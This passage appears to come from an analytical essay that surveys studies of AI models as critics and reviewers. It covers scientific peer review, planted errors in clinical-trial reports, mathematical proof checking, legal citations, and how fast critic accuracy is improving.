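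The models were strongest on work that people tend to skip because it takes so long. Scientists praised their checks of statistics and methods in 45 comments and their reading of the authors' code in 28. In a paper on using neural networks to describe electrons in solids, GPT-5.2 noticed that the central formula had separate terms for the two directions of electron spin, but the published algorithm multiplied two identical terms. A reader couldn't tell which version the authors had run. No other reviewer, human or AI, caught the mismatch. The scientist who rated this point was impressed and admitted that they don't regularly read the code, because it would take too much time.

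### Why the best score on the benchmark is about 50%

Kim and colleagues turned the ratings into an automatic test called PeerReview Bench, because repeating 469 hours of expert work for every new model would be impractical. The test covers 78 of the papers. Precision is the share of an AI review's criticisms that a model judges to be fully positive. Recall is the share of the human reviewers' fully positive criticisms that the AI review also makes.

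With the limit of five criticisms, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest F1 of the 12 models tested, at 50.9%, just ahead of the newer Opus 4.7 at 50.5%. Low recall is the main reason these scores were not higher. Opus 4.7 had a precision of 71.5% and a recall of 39.0%, and with the same recall and perfect precision, its F1 would still have been only 56%.

The limit explains some of this, since GPT-5.4's F1 rose from 41.4% to 58.6% when it could make fifteen criticisms. But longer reviews don't always help. OpenAIReview, a separate reviewing tool that also uses Opus 4.7, averaged 18.6 comments per paper, about four times as many as the same model made under the limit. Its recall was 41.0%, only two points higher. Nearly all the extra comments must have repeated earlier points or raised new ones that the human reviewers hadn't, and some of the new points may have been good.

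A human reviewer would probably score low too. Someone with the top-rated human's 48% share of fully positive criticisms, who also made 26% of another reviewer's points, would have an F1 of about 34%. This estimate is rough, because people may agree more on the best criticisms than on criticisms in general, but it suggests that a model with an F1 of 50% would score higher than a single human reviewer. The "human ceiling" that the paper says the scores fall well short of is the combined list of several people's best points, which no single reviewer came close to producing.

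The benchmark's precision scores need more caution than its recall. Three of the models also took part in the expert study, so the two sets of ratings can be compared:

| Model | Fully positive, rated by scientists | Fully positive, rated by a model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The papers aren't quite the same, but that can hardly explain a gap of 29 points. The model judge seems to rate criticisms much more leniently than the scientists do, at least those by GPT-5.2 and Claude. Kim and colleagues say the judge is too lenient towards technically detailed criticisms, and these two models may write more of them. The judge did rank the three models in the same order as the scientists, so the benchmark may show which model is better at reviewing. But GPT-5.4's precision of 94% doesn't mean that scientists would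 approve of 94% of its criticisms.

### King and Worthington's comparison with paid reviewers

In October 2026, Harvard researchers King and Worthington made the much stronger claim, in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, that by every measure they could construct, AI reviews are now better than reviews by well-paid human experts.

Earlier comparisons had mixed results. King and Worthington cite one on 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another, two editors of a cardiology journal rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing who had written each review, and scored the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

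King and Worthington's human reviews came from rapidPeer, a service they run that pays academics to review drafts before journal submission. King and Worthington say editors of major journals have called its reviews among the best they have seen. According to Times Higher Education, they took 134 of these reviews, covering 124 papers, and had Anthropic's Claude Opus write a matching review for each. The papers ranged from statistical analyses to purely qualitative work. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared each pair of reviews using rapidPeer's own criteria, and three former editors of leading journals did the same for 10 pairs chosen at random.

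GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in all 134 pairs, and the editors preferred it in 87% of their judgements. The AI reviews also averaged higher ratings in all seven areas, including methods, theory, and figures and tables. King told Times Higher Education that he had expected the study to justify human reviewing, and that rapidPeer would now have to change what it does. The result goes against the researchers' interests, which makes it less likely that they designed the study to favour AI.

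The most serious objection comes from the political scientist Musgrave, who points out that the judges didn't have the papers, so they could tell whether a review was specific, well organized and constructive, but not whether its criticisms were true. If a reviewer complains that a paper ignores a known bias in its data, a judge who hasn't read the paper will probably count this as a good, specific criticism, even if the paper deals with the bias at length. Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly made this complaint about the air pollution paper. In Kim and colleagues' study, the best human reviewers did better than every model on correctness, so leaving it out removes the one measure on which people were known to do better.

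The judges may also have preferred the style of the AI reviews. Models tend to favour text written by models, and longer, tidier reviews may impress people as well. The study partly addresses this by using a judge and a reviewer from different companies, which reduces the risk that the judge was recognizing its own style. The human editors also reached a similar conclusion. But models from different companies may favour the same kind of prose. Musgrave notes that King and Worthington acknowledge the bias but did not run a placebo test to separate style from substance. They could, for instance, have had a model rewrite the human reviews in the style of the AI ones without changing their content, or given the judges fluent AI reviews of the wrong papers.

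The human part of the experiment is also very small. If each of the three editors judged all 10 pairs, 87% is 26 judgements out of 30, but three opinions of the same pair aren't independent. Even if the AI review had been better in all 10 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be as low as about 70%, which would still favour the AI reviews but be far below the perfect score GPT-5.5 gave them.

Musgrave also objects to judging reviews against a fixed list of criteria, because a good human reviewer often concentrates on the few problems that matter most. Reviews score higher on such a list if they say something under every heading. Models are good at that, and when they critique photographs they cover far more topics than people do. In King and Worthington's defence, the criteria came from rapidPeer.

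Musgrave asked Claude Opus 5.5 to review the paper, and he says its review confirmed and extended his own criticisms. The model recommended major revisions. Musgrave considers the paper's claims overstated, but he calls the model's review convincing evidence for the paper's premise.

The two studies suggest that editors would probably find a good AI review at least as impressive as a good human one, but not that the AI review is more often correct. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, sensibly argues that the experiment is a limited demonstration that AI reviews can help authors improve their papers, and that decisions about what to publish still need an accountable editor and human reviewers whom the editor trusts.

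King and Worthington would go further, and think the most realistic change is for some journals to stop using human reviews routinely. The editor would read the paper, an AI review and the author's reply to that review, and use a human reviewer only when necessary. They also warn that AI reviews could push papers towards conventional ideas. Kim and colleagues' evidence that AI reviewers repeat one another makes this a practical concern, especially if many journals rely on the same few models.

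### AI reviews at conferences

Some conferences have started using AI reviews anyway, because they are running out of human reviewers. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* used to receive about 500 submissions every 60 days and now receives that many every 19, according to *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026). As reviews become less reliable, authors have more reason to submit careless papers and hope they get accepted by luck, which leaves even more papers to review.

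The largest trial so far took place at AAAI-26, an AI conference that received over 30,000 submissions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers added one clearly labelled AI review, without a score or recommendation, to the human reviews of every paper that reached full review. The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn, and could run code and search the web. It then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. Producing all 22,977 reviews took less than a day and cost less than $1 per paper.

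The organizers then asked authors and reviewers to rate individual reviews, both human and AI, by agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, the AI reviews did better than the human ones on six of nine criteria. Their biggest advantages were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points that the respondent hadn't considered (0.61) and suggesting better presentation (0.54). They were rated worse for overemphasizing minor issues (0.38), making technical errors of their own (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

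Respondents to the AAAI survey thought that the AI reviews both found more errors and made more errors than the human reviews. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study found something similar with more careful ratings. The AAAI survey measured only opinions, and nobody checked whether the errors that the AI reviews reported were real. The researchers separately tested the system on papers with planted errors, but that test measured recall and not precision.

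The survey's 5,834 responses were also unbalanced. Authors supplied about 65% of the ratings of human reviews but 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, while reviewers supplied most of the ratings of AI reviews. Unlike the AI reviews, the human reviews came with scores that could get the authors' papers rejected. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers did, so the overall averages may exaggerate the AI's advantage. Biswas and colleagues also point out that people chose whether to respond.

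Respondents were less enthusiastic when asked more specific questions. Among reviewers and the senior members who oversee them, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found something a person would have struggled to catch, but 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said that it had changed their evaluation of the paper. The most frequent complaint in written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty and importance poorly.

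Google tried giving authors AI feedback on their papers before they submitted them to STOC 2026, a leading conference on theoretical computer science. The tool returned comments within 24 hours, using an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning and combines them. According to Google's announcement, reproduced in AI Central's *Fixing Science with AI*, 97% of the more than 120 people who answered a survey found the feedback helpful and would use the tool again.

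That figure is weak evidence of how often the comments were correct. Authors know their own proofs well, so they can discard the bad comments and still find the rest helpful, like the labellers in OpenAI's 2022 experiment. An editor or a student without that knowledge would find it harder to identify the bad comments.

One author's account is better evidence than the survey. The tool found a bug that made the paper's proof "entirely incorrect", and the author called it embarrassingly simple and said it had escaped notice for months. Authors are in a good position to confirm an error in their own proof and have no motive to invent one.

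## Planted errors in papers: models against human reviewers

Authors can confirm the errors a critic finds in their paper, but they can't count the ones it missed. Testers can count the missed errors if they planted them themselves. The medical journal *BMJ* tested its human reviewers this way long before chatbots existed, and in October 2026 researchers gave the same manuscripts to 15 language models. The best model found 96% of the planted errors, while the human reviewers had found 27%.

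The preprint *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials* comes from a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California. As in the studies of peer review, people wrote the criticised papers, but here the errors were planted. The human score comes from an experiment with a different purpose, and the comparison depends heavily on what those reviewers thought their task was.

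### The *BMJ* trial

*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) tested whether training would improve the *BMJ*'s reviewers. The team took three published reports of randomised trials, in which researchers assign participants to treatments by chance. The trials covered topics that doctors in any specialty could judge, such as medical records. The team disguised each paper and inserted nine major and five minor errors.

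All the reviewers assessed the first paper. Some then attended a one-day workshop, others received a package to study at home, and a control group got no training. A second paper followed two to three months after the training, and a third about six months later.

A later analysis by Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, covers 607 reviewers. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review.

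Training helped only a little:

| Major errors found, out of nine | No training | Home-study package | One-day workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper | 2.13 | 3.14 | 2.96 |
| Third paper | 2.71 | 3.37 | 3.18 |

Reviewers noticed biased randomisation more often than any other planted error, but many still missed it, even though it can invalidate a trial. Suppose a clinic gives patients a new treatment on even dates and the old one on odd dates. On an odd date, a doctor who believes in the new treatment can ask the patients most likely to recover to come back the next day, making it look better than it is.

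Most reviewers still reached the right verdict, which was to reject the papers because they were so poor. For the second paper, between 76% and 92% of reviewers in each group recommended rejection. The reviewers found about a third of the major errors, so their reviews would have been fairly useful to an editor who wanted only a decision, but not to an author who wanted to repair the paper.

Other tests of human reviewers had similar results. *The Peer Review Process*, a historical overview, describes a 1998 study in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn planted eight errors in a paper and no reviewer found more than five.

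### Fifteen models on the same manuscripts

None of the 15 models had special training in assessing medical papers, according to the Polish technology site Geekweek. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, and the weakest model found more than half of the errors. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found 94% and GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, found 86%. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, found between 66% and 89%. The models' average review times ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes.

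The three manuscripts contain only 42 planted errors between them, so a single error is worth 2.4 percentage points. Small differences between the leading models therefore mean little. The gap between 27% and 96% is far too large to dismiss in this way. (The 27% is slightly lower than the shares in the 2008 analysis, perhaps because it includes minor errors.)

The *BMJ* had put the test papers and descriptions of their errors on its website, so the models could have memorised the answers during training. To check, Rust's team ran a second test on 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended, and gave the models no internet access. The best score rose to 99%. Scores should have fallen sharply if the models had merely remembered the old answers.

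The second test used new papers but the same 14 types of error as the first, according to Gomenyuk's (2026) article for the Russian science site N + 1, *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*. These errors included biased assignment to groups, weaknesses in how researchers measured a treatment's effect, and problems with ethical approval. The new papers rule out memory of particular texts as an explanation for the models' results, but the test doesn't show how well models find other types of error.

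Two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, graded the reviews against a fixed answer key without being told which critic had written them. The winner is also an Anthropic model, and a judge may favour its own company's style. But the judges only had to decide whether a review mentioned a listed error, which leaves less room for such a preference than choosing the better of two reviews. In the *BMJ* trial, two researchers counted the errors in each human review, and their counts agreed closely.

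### Flags on unaltered papers

Rust's team also gave the models papers without planted errors. The models reported problems in 14% to 29% of these control cases, so they weren't just making the same 14 complaints about every trial. But if most of those reports were false, that rate is much higher than an editor would want.

The consequences depend on how common the errors are. The table applies the earlier calculation on the share of flawed work to a single type of error, such as biased randomisation. It assumes that the model reports the error in 96% of the trials that have it, and in either 14% or 29% of those that don't.

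| Trials that have the error | Share of flags that are right, at 14% | Share of flags that are right, at 29% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 77% |
| 10% | 43% | 27% |
| 5% | 27% | 15% |

If one trial in ten had biased randomisation, more than half of the model's warnings about it would be wrong, even though the model caught almost every real case. A journal could accept this if an editor needed only a minute to check how the researchers assigned the patients, but a warning would be a bad reason to reject a paper automatically.

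Geekweek doesn't make clear what counts as a "case" in its 14% to 29% range, or break the range down by model. If the range is the chance that a model raises any objection to a sound trial, at least 71% of sound trials would draw no complaint. If it applies to each of the 14 types of error separately, the average sound trial would draw between two and four unfounded complaints.

Some of these flags were probably correct. The models flagged unaltered articles from leading journals, including *JAMA* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, most often for conclusions that went further than the results, and published papers do overstate their conclusions. If half of the flags on control papers were correct, the false-alarm rate would be 7% to 14.5%, and in the row for one trial in ten, about 42% to 60% of warnings would be right. Experts would have to examine the flags to determine how many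 were correct.

No human false-alarm rate is available for comparison. Schroter and colleagues sent their reviewers only papers with planted errors, and recorded the errors found, the quality of the review, the time taken and the recommendation. Mistaken criticisms did not lower a reviewer's count of errors found, so people and models can be compared only on recall.

### How good is the human baseline?

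Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies peer review, told *Science* that the comparison is a little unfair because a model doesn't stop looking for errors. The *BMJ* reviewers received the journal's standard guidance and weren't asked for a complete list, so they could stop once they had found a reason to reject the paper. Schroter and colleagues raised the possibility in 2004 that reviewers had done this.

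Early stopping can't explain all the unreported errors, though. Reviewers who didn't recommend rejection had no fatal flaw to make them stop reading, yet they found fewer errors than those who did recommend it. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed its biased randomisation, compared with less than 40% of those who didn't reject it. It is much more likely that this second group missed the errors than that they didn't bother to list them. Some may have noticed a flaw and thought it not worth mentioning, but that seems unlikely for one so serious.

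The reviewers had other reasons to underperform. They were unpaid, and knowing that the papers were part of a study may have made the task feel artificial. But knowing that someone would assess their reviews may also have made them more careful. Some discovered that the papers came from published articles, and either assumed that the papers must be good or realised that somebody had tampered with them and looked harder for errors.

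The baseline is also older than its 2008 date. The *BMJ* accepted the first report of the trial in November 2003, so the reviews are more than twenty years old. Standards for reporting trials have developed since then, and the models learned from the later guidelines. For example, a reviewer today may be more likely to ask how researchers concealed the assignment of patients, because authors now routinely have to explain it.

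Better guidance probably wouldn't close the gap by itself. After studying how to assess a randomised trial, the best group in the *BMJ* experiment still found only 37% of the major errors. Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. It also concluded that emails reminding reviewers to check the items on a reporting checklist probably make little or no difference to how completely authors report their work.

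Journals normally use more than one reviewer, so a single reviewer's score is a low standard to compare models against. If three reviewers each had an independent 27% chance of finding any given error, together they would find 61% of the errors. Real panels would probably find fewer, because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious flaws. Even 61% is well below Claude Opus 5.5's score, though above the weakest model's.

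### What a fair rematch would need

A new experiment should pay people who currently review clinical trials to list every methodological error they can find, and give the models the same instructions and papers. Instructions affect models too. In a 2023 experiment by Liu and Shah, GPT-4 struggled to find the flaws in 13 papers when asked to review them, but did better when told to look for errors.

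Some of the human reviewers should use a structured checklist. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* offers a possible design. It compared the usual review process with 119 early-career reviewers who used an online tool based on CONSORT, the main guideline for reporting randomised trials. Only 16% of them had any training in peer review. If a checklist helped similarly inexperienced reviewers find most of the planted errors, the models' advantage would seem to come more from thorough checking than from better judgement.

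Some of the papers should be sound, and the judges should count false criticisms from both people and models. The same judges should grade all the reviews, which should first be rewritten in a common format because a model's review is often easy to recognise. The errors should also vary in difficulty. According to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2025), Shah's team has done this with reviewers at leading AI conferences by planting a blatant error in one paper and less obvious ones in two others.

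A third group should review the papers with a model's help. Rust has said that he won't review another paper without AI, and that leaving the assessment of medical research to people alone is becoming dangerous and unethical. His results suggest that a model would catch many errors that a reviewer misses. But they don't show how many of its warnings a busy reviewer would check, or how many false warnings would end up in the report to the author.

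### One hidden error in a machine-learning paper

Less than a year earlier, models had done much worse on another test with planted errors. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), including Shah, took papers accepted at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning and had a model rewrite passages in each so that one of its main claims no longer held. After filtering out trivial changes, they had 713 pairs of a paper and an error. Gemini 2.5 Pro had planted 448 of the errors and GPT-5 the other 265.

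Suppose a paper claims that a new method needs half as much memory as an older one. A planted error might make the older method process twice as much data at once, so that the saving comes from the set-up rather than the method. The altered passage would still read smoothly, and a reader would have to compare it with a claim several pages away to notice the problem.

The critic reads the whole paper and ranks the passages most likely to contain a serious error. It succeeds if the planted error is in one of the top three passages, or in one of the top ten under the looser rule.

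| Model | Found within three passages | Found within ten passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

With ten guesses per paper, a person using GPT-5 would have to read about 26 passages for every planted error found. With three guesses, they would read about 16, but the model would miss more than four in five planted errors. Some of the passages without planted errors may have contained mistakes already in the papers, though the researchers chose peer-reviewed papers partly to reduce this risk.

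Nobody measured how people would do on these papers, so a score of 39%, though far below 96%, could be better or worse than a typical conference reviewer's.

### Why one test gives 39% and the other 96%

Newer models are part of the explanation. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and models improved a great deal in between. Scores in the clinical test also ranged from 53% to 99% depending on the model, with everything else kept the same.

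In November 2025, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* tested models on reports of clinical trials. The models could recognise items that were reported well, but they couldn't reliably detect omissions or methodological flaws. Less than a year later, newer models found nearly all the planted flaws in the same kind of paper. But the earlier study asked models to judge each item of a guideline instead of searching freely for errors, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

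The kind of error probably matters just as much. Every randomised trial needs a fair method of assigning patients, a sound way to measure the outcome and approval from an ethics committee. A critic that knows these requirements can check them one by one without understanding much about the treatment. No such checklist exists for the errors in *FLAWS*, because each one breaks a claim specific to its paper. Some of the papers are theoretical, so finding the error may mean following a derivation.

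The scoring rules also differ. In the clinical test, a review got credit for mentioning an error listed in the answer key. *FLAWS* required the model to identify the passage containing the error and rank it among the ten most suspicious. In the invented example, a critic that wrote "the comparison with the older method seems unfair" would have identified the problem but still failed if it highlighted the results instead of the altered set-up. With mathematical proofs, too, models often recognize that a proof is wrong but misidentify where the error is.

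The models named in press accounts of the clinical preprint are all newer than the five in *FLAWS*, so both model ability and test difficulty changed, and it isn't possible to say how much of the 57-point gap comes from each. The simplest way to separate them would be to run Claude Opus 5.5 on *FLAWS* and GPT-5 on the clinical papers. Newer models would explain most of the gap if Opus also scored above 90% on *FLAWS*, while the change of test would explain most of it if GPT-5 found 80% of the clinical errors.

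### Errors that nobody planted

High recall on planted errors may not carry over to authors' unintentional mistakes. Someone planting an error usually changes one part of a sound paper, which can make that part contradict the rest. An author who misunderstands a statistical method is likely to misunderstand it consistently, so there may be no contradiction to find. But unintentional errors can also be easier to find, since nobody has tried to hide them.

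Papers withdrawn by their authors are one source of natural errors. Xi and colleagues point out that the withdrawal notes are often too vague for readers to locate the error. Son and colleagues avoided this problem by having people identify the errors, but that yielded a set of only 91 errors in 83 papers.

In a survey of 733 researchers who had submitted papers to the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, 35% said that Google's Paper Assistant Tool had identified errors in their manuscripts, and 31% had run additional experiments because of its feedback, according to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*. The tool often helped, but these figures don't measure how many false errors researchers had to read through.

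Researchers can also have models repeat a paper's work instead of only reading it. SAI Labs did this with 168 papers chosen for talks at the same conference, Qazinform reports. Of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the models reproduced more than two claims in only 34 and more than 80% of the claims in eight. A failed attempt doesn't prove that a paper is wrong, because the model may have lacked the right data or made a mistake.

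The most useful figures on precision come from *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2025), a study led from Stanford University. It used a checker based on GPT-5 to search published AI papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, calculations and figures, and excluded matters of opinion such as novelty. Human experts examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. Most of the mistakes were minor.

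This is encouraging given how poorly GPT-5 did on *FLAWS*, but the audit measures how many of the reported mistakes are real, while *FLAWS* measures whether the model found one particular mistake. GPT-5 could correctly report five small mistakes in a paper and still miss the error that invalidates its main claim.

The checker reported an average of 3.8 mistakes per NeurIPS paper in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. If 83.2% of the reports were correct in both years, that is about 3.2 real mistakes per paper in 2021 and 4.9 in 2025. Careless work could explain the increase, but so could longer papers, which have more room for mistakes.

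## How fast critiques are improving

The studies described so far span four years, but their best scores don't form a trend. The table lists the scores and shows why.

| Year | Work criticised | Who wrote it | Best critic | Its score | Human baseline | How researchers established correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Summaries with a hidden flaw | People | OpenAI's critic, assisting people | 45% of hidden flaws found | 27%, people alone | The writer recorded the flaw |
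| 2024 | Short programs with natural errors | ChatGPT | CriticGPT | Preferred in 63% of comparisons | Contractors, as the other side of each comparison | Raters' preferences |
| 2025 | Olympiad solutions | Three models | GPT-5 | 89.7% balanced accuracy | None | Experts labelled every step |
| 2025 | Competition proofs | DeepSeek's models | DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier | Average grade of 0.96 out of 1 | None | Another DeepSeek model graded the critiques |
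| 2026 | University proofs | Several models | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.1 out of 100 | None | A model compared critiques with experts' analyses |
| 2026 | Merged code changes | Programmers | GPT-5-mini | 33.7% of known bugs found | None | Users later reported the bugs |
| 2026 | Chat answers | Models | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasons matched in 73.9% of right choices | None | One person's written reasons |
| 2026 | Research papers | Scientists | GPT-5.2 | 60.0% of criticisms fully positive | 48.2%, top-rated reviewer | Scientists rated each criticism |
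| 2026 | Clinical trial reports with planted errors | Researchers | Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% of errors found | 27%, journal reviewers | A list of the planted errors |

The results for the summaries and the clinical trial reports don't form a series. The best score was 45% on the summaries and 96% on the reports, but the 45% was for people with a critic's help and the 96% was for a model alone. People working alone found 27% of the flaws in both tests, but their tasks were too different for the match to be more than a coincidence. The labellers in 2022 checked a short summary against a text in front of them, while the medical reviewers assessed whole papers for a journal that hadn't asked for a complete list of errors.

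The scores in the rows on proofs are not on the same scale. GPT-5's score counts only its verdicts, DeepSeek's comes from the company's own grader, and the score for university proofs includes credit for the reasons given.

Comparing a critic with the people in the same row is safer. The critic has the higher figure in all four rows with a human baseline, but a different measure can reverse the result. For example, scientists rated a higher share of GPT-5.2's criticisms fully positive, but they also judged it wrong more often than the top-rated reviewer.

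### ProcessBench

Measuring how fast critiques are improving requires scoring successive models on the same test by the same rule. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, December 2024) provides such a test, and newer work such as *GPRM* (2026) still uses it. It has 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. For each one, a critic has to identify the first step that contains an error or say that the solution has no errors.

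In one problem, the goal is to find a whole number *n* between 0 and 180 for which cos *n*° equals cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360° to get 208°. The next step uses cos *θ* = cos(180° − *θ*), which is wrong because the two cosines have opposite signs. A critic gets credit for identifying that step.

The score is the harmonic mean of how often the critic identifies the faulty step in a flawed solution and how often it accepts a sound one. Explanations are not scored, so the test measures how well a critic locates errors rather than the quality of its whole critique. Experts with doctoral-level training labelled the solutions, and each label required three of them to agree. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three of up to five experts agreed, so the test probably leaves out many of the errors that are hardest to locate.

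| Critic | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 version | 61.9 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | November 2024 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 58.0 |

Llama's score doubled in eight months with no change in model size. The largest jump, from GPT-4o to o1-mini, took about five weeks. o1-mini was one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Extending a trend line through those two scores by a year would make no sense, because the jump reflects the arrival of a new method.

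Most of the later results come from process reward models, which are small or medium-sized models that score each step without explaining the score. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced one with 7 billion parameters that beat GPT-4o but not o1-mini. *GenPRM* (2025) reports a score of 78.3 for the 72-billion-parameter version. A model from the same Qwen series still ranked first among the reward models compared in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026).

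The strongest general models are mostly missing from these comparisons. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, a June 2026 survey, lists o1-mini's scores on the test but none for GPT-5.

*OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested some newer open models on the same solutions. It defines F1 differently, but its accuracy and F1 figures together are enough to estimate the original score. The estimate for the 72-billion-parameter reward model is about 79, close to its published 78.3, so the conversion seems sound. The estimate for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is about 86. An open model had therefore roughly caught up with o1-mini after eleven months, but these results don't show how far the best models have surpassed o1-mini.

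Wu and colleagues consider the test saturated, because most reasoning models now detect whether a solution contains an error with an F1 above 90. Finding the exact step is still harder. gpt-oss-120b was right 96.2% of the time when detecting whether there was an error, and 84.7% of the time when identifying the step. Accepting answers one step away raises the second figure to 90.4%, so some of the remaining failures may reflect disagreement about where an error begins.

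### Successive models on other tests

Reasoning has the same effect on Pandit and colleagues' set of olympiad solutions. When asked to name the first wrong step, GPT-4.1 scored 21.3, o3 57.3 and GPT-5 69.7, on the same scale as ProcessBench. OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model, in the same week of April 2025 as GPT-4.1, which is not one, so the passage of time does not explain the 36-point gap between them.

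A single model also critiques better when it reasons more. Raising gpt-oss-120b from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting increased its score for labelling every step from 61.5 to 74.6. GPT-5 gained about 9 points from the same change, almost as much as the 10.5-point difference between o3 and GPT-5. A study that runs an old model at a low setting and a new one at a high setting could easily double the apparent progress.

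*Is this Citation on Point?* tested models from three companies on citations in legal briefs. The table shows how often they caught wrong citations in the harder of two sets, and how often they objected to correct ones.

| Critic | Wrong citations caught | Correct citations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5 | 77.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.6% | 28.5% |
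| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.7% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 11.9% |

OpenAI's later models catch about as many wrong citations as GPT-4o but raise far fewer false alarms, which makes them much more useful where most citations are correct. GPT-4o caught so many because it objected to half of the citations it checked, so counting only the errors caught misses most of the improvement since 2024.

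In reviews of scientific papers, precision also improved but recall did not. When Kim and colleagues limited models to five criticisms per paper, F1 fell from 47 for GPT-5.2 to 41 for GPT-5.4 because recall dropped.

Models have become much better at a related skill, writing programs that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task. *VerifierBench* (2026) measures this by adding the percentage of successful attempts that the program accepts to the percentage of failed attempts that it rejects, then subtracting 100, so guessing scores about 0. On 95 tasks that involve calls to software tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, scored 54.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol, from 2026, scored 85.2. Scores were lower on 80 tasks that depend on the state in which the agent leaves its environment. Gemini scored −10.6 on these, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.6.

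### Why percentage points mislead

A score can't rise above 100%, so equal improvements add fewer points as it gets closer to that limit. Odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, avoid this problem. A critic that catches 80% of errors has odds of 4. Pandit and colleagues' results for single steps show the difference between measuring in points and in odds (the figures for o3 are calculated from its two summary scores).

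| Critic | Released | Incorrect steps flagged | Odds | Incorrect steps missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 14.1% | 0.16 | 85.9% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 62.3% | 1.65 | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 78.7% | 3.69 | 21.3% |

GPT-5 missed 43% fewer errors than o3, which had missed 56% fewer than GPT-4.1. These reductions are fairly similar, although the score rose by 16 points from o3 to GPT-5 and by 48 from GPT-4.1 to o3. If each of the next three models also missed 43% fewer errors than the one before, the score would rise by 9, then 5, then 3 points, even though the rate of improvement hadn't changed.

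The next table applies the same measure to successive models from one company. It leaves out GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 because comparing them with a later reasoning model would mostly measure the switch to reasoning. The interval for the university proofs is an upper estimate.

| Test | Models | Interval | Flaws missed | False alarms | Change in missed flaws, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad steps | o3 to GPT-5 | 4 months | 37.7% to 21.3% | 4.9% to 5.6% | −84% |
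| University proofs | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | 6 months | 35.0% to 26.7% | 33.1% to 21.1% | −42% |
| Legal citations | GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 | 7 months | 23.0% to 18.0% | 14.4% to 14.4% | −34% |
| Legal citations | Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | 11 months | 17.3% to 17.3% | 16.3% to 11.9% | 0% |
| Legal citations | Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.6 | 9 months | 31.4% to 35.4% | 28.5% to 18.6% | +17% |

The median is a fall of about a third per year, but the values vary too widely for it to serve as a general law. Each row also compares only two models, and extrapolating a four-month change to a full year magnifies any chance variation. In every row, the newer model made fewer mistakes of at least one kind. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 improved only by missing fewer flaws. Claude and Gemini improved only by raising fewer false alarms, which a yearly rate for recall alone would not measure.

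### Are critics keeping up with generators?

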